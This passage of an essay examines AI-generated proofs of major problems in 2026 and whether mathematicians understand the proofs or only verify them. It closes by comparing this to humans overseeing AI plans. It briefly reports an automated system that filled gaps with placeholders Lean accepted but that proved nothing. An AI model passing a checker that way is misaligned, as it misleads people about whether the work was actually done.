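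The written proof has 166 pages, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. Soon after the announcement, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that, as far as was publicly known, no one had read the whole proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes two early follow-up papers that took the theorem as given and examined what it depends on, without checking the proof.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the paper and the Lean code do not contain the same argument. One of the paper's lemmas is about undoing a derivative. It takes a function on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and bounds the first *m* derivatives of the result using *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function. The matching Lean theorem needs *m* + 5.

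The paper's proof breaks the function into waves, each with a frequency *k*. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave in proportion to its frequency, and knowing more derivatives of the original function limits how large the high-frequency waves can be. With *s* extra derivatives, each wave contributes at most a constant times

(1 + |*k*|)^(1 − *s*).

In two dimensions, these contributions add up to a finite total only if the exponent is below −2. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which gives an exponent of −3, while the Lean proof uses five and sums a different series with an exponent of −4. A bound on the effect of pressure also differs between the two, in both form and proof.

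None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician studying the 166 pages cannot rely on the Lean code to catch mistakes in them, and has to check them like any other paper.

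The same authors also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This is a worst-case result, though, and when they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma on derivatives, it found the extra derivative in less than three and a half minutes. A reader with such an assistant has a better chance of finding these errors than one who reads the code without help.

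A related result had an easier reception. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI models to prove blowup for the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They had a Lean proof by 22 August. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first proof that Alpöge sent him, written by a language model, "the most horrendous I have ever read". Yet he later explained the main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call, as Gamburd recounts. This result therefore also counts as verified, and as understood by at least one of its authors. Buckmaster called one of the three papers they released "AI slop" and apologised for how rough it still was.

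### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis: verified but not understood

On 26 October OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians wanted a proof that the theory exists, meaning that its equations make sense without approximation. OpenAI said a model had proved this in 1,147 pages. The model did not solve the other half of the problem, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

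OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They published the code but not the written proof, so no one else has read it yet.

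This is the clearest example of readers verifying a proof without understanding it, because the physicists were competent and stated plainly what they had verified and what they had not understood. It does not show that they were incapable of understanding the proof, because they had little more than two weeks between the announcement and their verdict, and the question they were answering did not require them to follow the argument.

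Ten days later, Alpöge claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in a four-page note he posted. He had chosen the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude had then "far outpaced" him. The full argument existed only as Lean code. In a footnote, he warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times.

James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it, but a later article in the same newspaper says that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the code states the real problem. If it does, the person who directed the work could vouch that the proof was correct before he could explain it.

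On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims blowup for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, the version of the problem that OpenAI had not settled. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not released by late November, so outsiders could not yet complete even the mechanical check.

### Understood and found wrong

By late November, none of the year's celebrated results belonged to this group. The nearest case is a first attempt to formalise the unit distance proof. Park describes how an automated system filled gaps in the background theory with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. People found the problem because they knew what the missing definitions should have contained.

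Mistakes are scarce in the AI proofs that mathematicians read, partly because companies remove them first. A model may produce thousands of flawed arguments on the way to a proof, and the ones that fail in Lean never reach a reader. This is good for mathematics, but it removes the best evidence about comprehension, because mathematicians who have seen only correct proofs have had no chance to show that they would notice an incorrect one.

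An experimenter could insert errors into the proofs herself. The lemma about undoing a derivative would work well for this. She could change *m* + 4 to *m* + 3 in the statement, adjust the proof to look consistent, and ask specialists whether it holds. Anyone who has understood the argument can see that the exponent is now −2, so the total is infinite and the proof fails. A specialist who knows only that the original lemma is true would not have this reason to object. The experimenter should also include unaltered lemmas to measure how often readers object to correct ones.

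### How people rewrite a proof

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) offers a "readable and accessible version" of one part of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lei and Ren work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Lei had studied related flows for years. They first posted the paper in September, and it now runs to about 180 pages, longer than OpenAI's entire proof.

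The proof spans two papers. Part I builds a flow that nearly satisfies the equations, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) removes the main remaining error by adding rapid oscillations. The introduction to Part I lists the exact properties that Part II needs. A reader can therefore learn how the oscillations work without first mastering how the flow was built, and can check each part separately.

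The flow is a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up. Under the paper's formulas, whenever the time left before blowup falls to a quarter, the vortex becomes half as wide and a little more than half as long, and its speed slightly more than doubles. Its volume therefore falls to about an eighth, while the square of its speed grows about fourfold. Energy depends on the product of the two, so the energy in the core roughly halves, and a reader can see why infinite speed doesn't require infinite energy.

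Lei and Ren also add a simpler, linear set of equations for the centre of the vortex, which was not in the original. The centre has to satisfy several conditions, one of which is that a quantity they call κ must be greater than 2. In the linear model, κ is above 3 at the edge of the core, and they show that the true equations stay close enough to the model for κ to be at least 2.5 there. A bare calculation would establish that the condition holds, but the model also shows why the original proof uses a particular flow along the axis and how much room there is for error.

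The paper gives a roadmap of more than 30 pages before the detailed construction. It explains what each region of the vortex has to accomplish, starting with the outer part and then moving to the part around the axis. Changing the flow in one region may disturb five totals that have to come out right, so the construction reserves another region for correcting them. A student who knows this can see the reason for many steps that would otherwise look arbitrary.

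Lei and Ren say that they "claim no original mathematical contribution", though the linear model is new. A practical difficulty with this kind of work is that it takes a specialist months without producing a new theorem, and mathematicians usually build their careers on new theorems.

Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, did the same for a companion result from OpenAI, which concerns a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. The proof adds smaller and smaller waves to a smooth flow, and each wave grows until it can drive the next. If the final flow stayed smooth, it would have to remain close to each stage of this construction. But the velocity changes more steeply at each stage, without limit, so the final flow cannot stay smooth. Zheng reorganised the argument over more than 100 pages and expanded the steps that connect one stage to the next.

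His overview also points out that the proof gives a latest possible time for the blowup but not the exact time or place, and that it does not show the blowup would survive a small change in the starting flow. Lean checks whether the stated theorem follows, but a person has to work out which related theorems the same argument does not prove.

These papers are strong evidence that specialists can follow much of OpenAI's work, but they are not quite an independent check of it. Lei and Ren aimed to present the construction clearly, and no one appears to have published a referee's verdict on all 166 original pages by late November.

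### Is understanding falling behind?

Park argues that there is a shortage of people who can understand proofs, a skill that takes years of training even though machines can now produce the proofs themselves. He lists signs that American universities are training fewer such people. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard more than halved the number it admits, and Chicago said it would take 30 percent fewer. *The Industrialization of Research* warns that this decline could reinforce itself, because an institution that can get results from a machine has less reason to train the students who would one day check them.

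Gamburd compares the new proofs with earlier ones that relied on computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. No one went through every case, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the machine assembled the strategy too, though from ideas that people had developed. Gamburd expects later proofs to be too long and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because the training rewards a proof that passes the checker whether or not a human can read it.

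On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao used Navier–Stokes as his example of how AI could damage a field. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) paraphrases his scenario, in which a company runs the entire search in private and technically solves the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Mathematicians usually learn from failed approaches and partial results as well as from the final proof, and a private search leaves them only the proof.

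The more hopeful view is that understanding normally comes later. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge's decision to release a proof he could not yet explain. He compared it to finding the right volume in a library of all possible books, and wrote, "Now the work on RH [the Riemann hypothesis] can begin". Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. But Brian Conrad of Stanford University called the release "frankly completely outrageous", Hindustan Times reports.

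The evidence from 2026 supports the hopeful view for single proofs that specialists care about. The unit distance proof had a human version on the day of its release, and the Navier–Stokes proof had a partial one within weeks. A certificate helps because it shows specialists that an ugly argument is worth their time. It helps less when the paper and the code contain different arguments.

The number of papers is a separate problem. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need almost 14 years to read them all. By the end of the month, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London were complaining about papers that Hindustan Times described as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Even if people could understand any one of these papers, they may understand a shrinking share of the total. Park's figures on doctoral students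 are more relevant to this problem than to any single proof.

An overseer who has to approve an AI system's plan before it goes ahead is worse off than a mathematician, because the overseer can't skip the plan or put off reading it. Mathematicians can leave an unimportant theorem unread and come back to an important one ten years later.

### How close the readers came to superhuman reasoning

These systems used human ideas to reach results that no human had reached. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on a method of adding infinitely many layers to a flow, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing by hand. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban published in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did what a larger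 group of humans could have done, and its steps belong to a subject humans already know.

Gowers said in August that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples, which the models found by drawing on wide knowledge and searching where people would expect to find little. Such a proof can surprise its readers even if they already know every concept it uses. Conitzer's ants had a harder problem because they lacked the concepts they needed.

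The readers were also unusually well prepared. Before he explained OpenAI's Euler proof, Zheng had written a paper with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa on a closely related equation. His success shows that someone who helped develop the method behind the proof can follow it. Few people will have that background when the reasoning concerns a subject no human has worked on.

These specialists read a text written for them. OpenAI says that its agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At roughly 1,000 tokens a page, the 166 pages contain about one token for every 800,000 the agents produced. The agents' 2.7 million messages to one another are closer to machine-native reasoning, but the people who rewrote the proof worked from the paper.

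The public also saw only a selection of the system's work. OpenAI set the system to work on every open Millennium problem and several others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when that looked most promising. It used more than half of the 300 billion tokens on other problems, and its announcement reports success on only one of those. Outsiders cannot estimate from the successes how much of the system's work people could follow, and the same limit applies to the concepts that Schut and colleagues chose for their grandmasters. Some of the unpublished attempts may have simply failed, while others may have contained sound ideas that nobody at the company recognised.

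The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test in which an AI prover is given a famous conjecture but no outside data or theory, much as AlphaZero learned without human games. He expects the prover to fail, because most deep theorems depend on theories that people built up over generations. If it succeeded, he says in a remark quoted by Gamburd, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why. The prover would have to invent its own theory, and people trying to read that theory would be much closer to the position of humans facing a superintelligence.

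The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem could provide a milder version of this test. Witten thinks a proof about massless particles is far off, because nobody has done work on it comparable to Balaban's on the first half. If a model found such a proof, mathematicians reading it would have no human version to start from.
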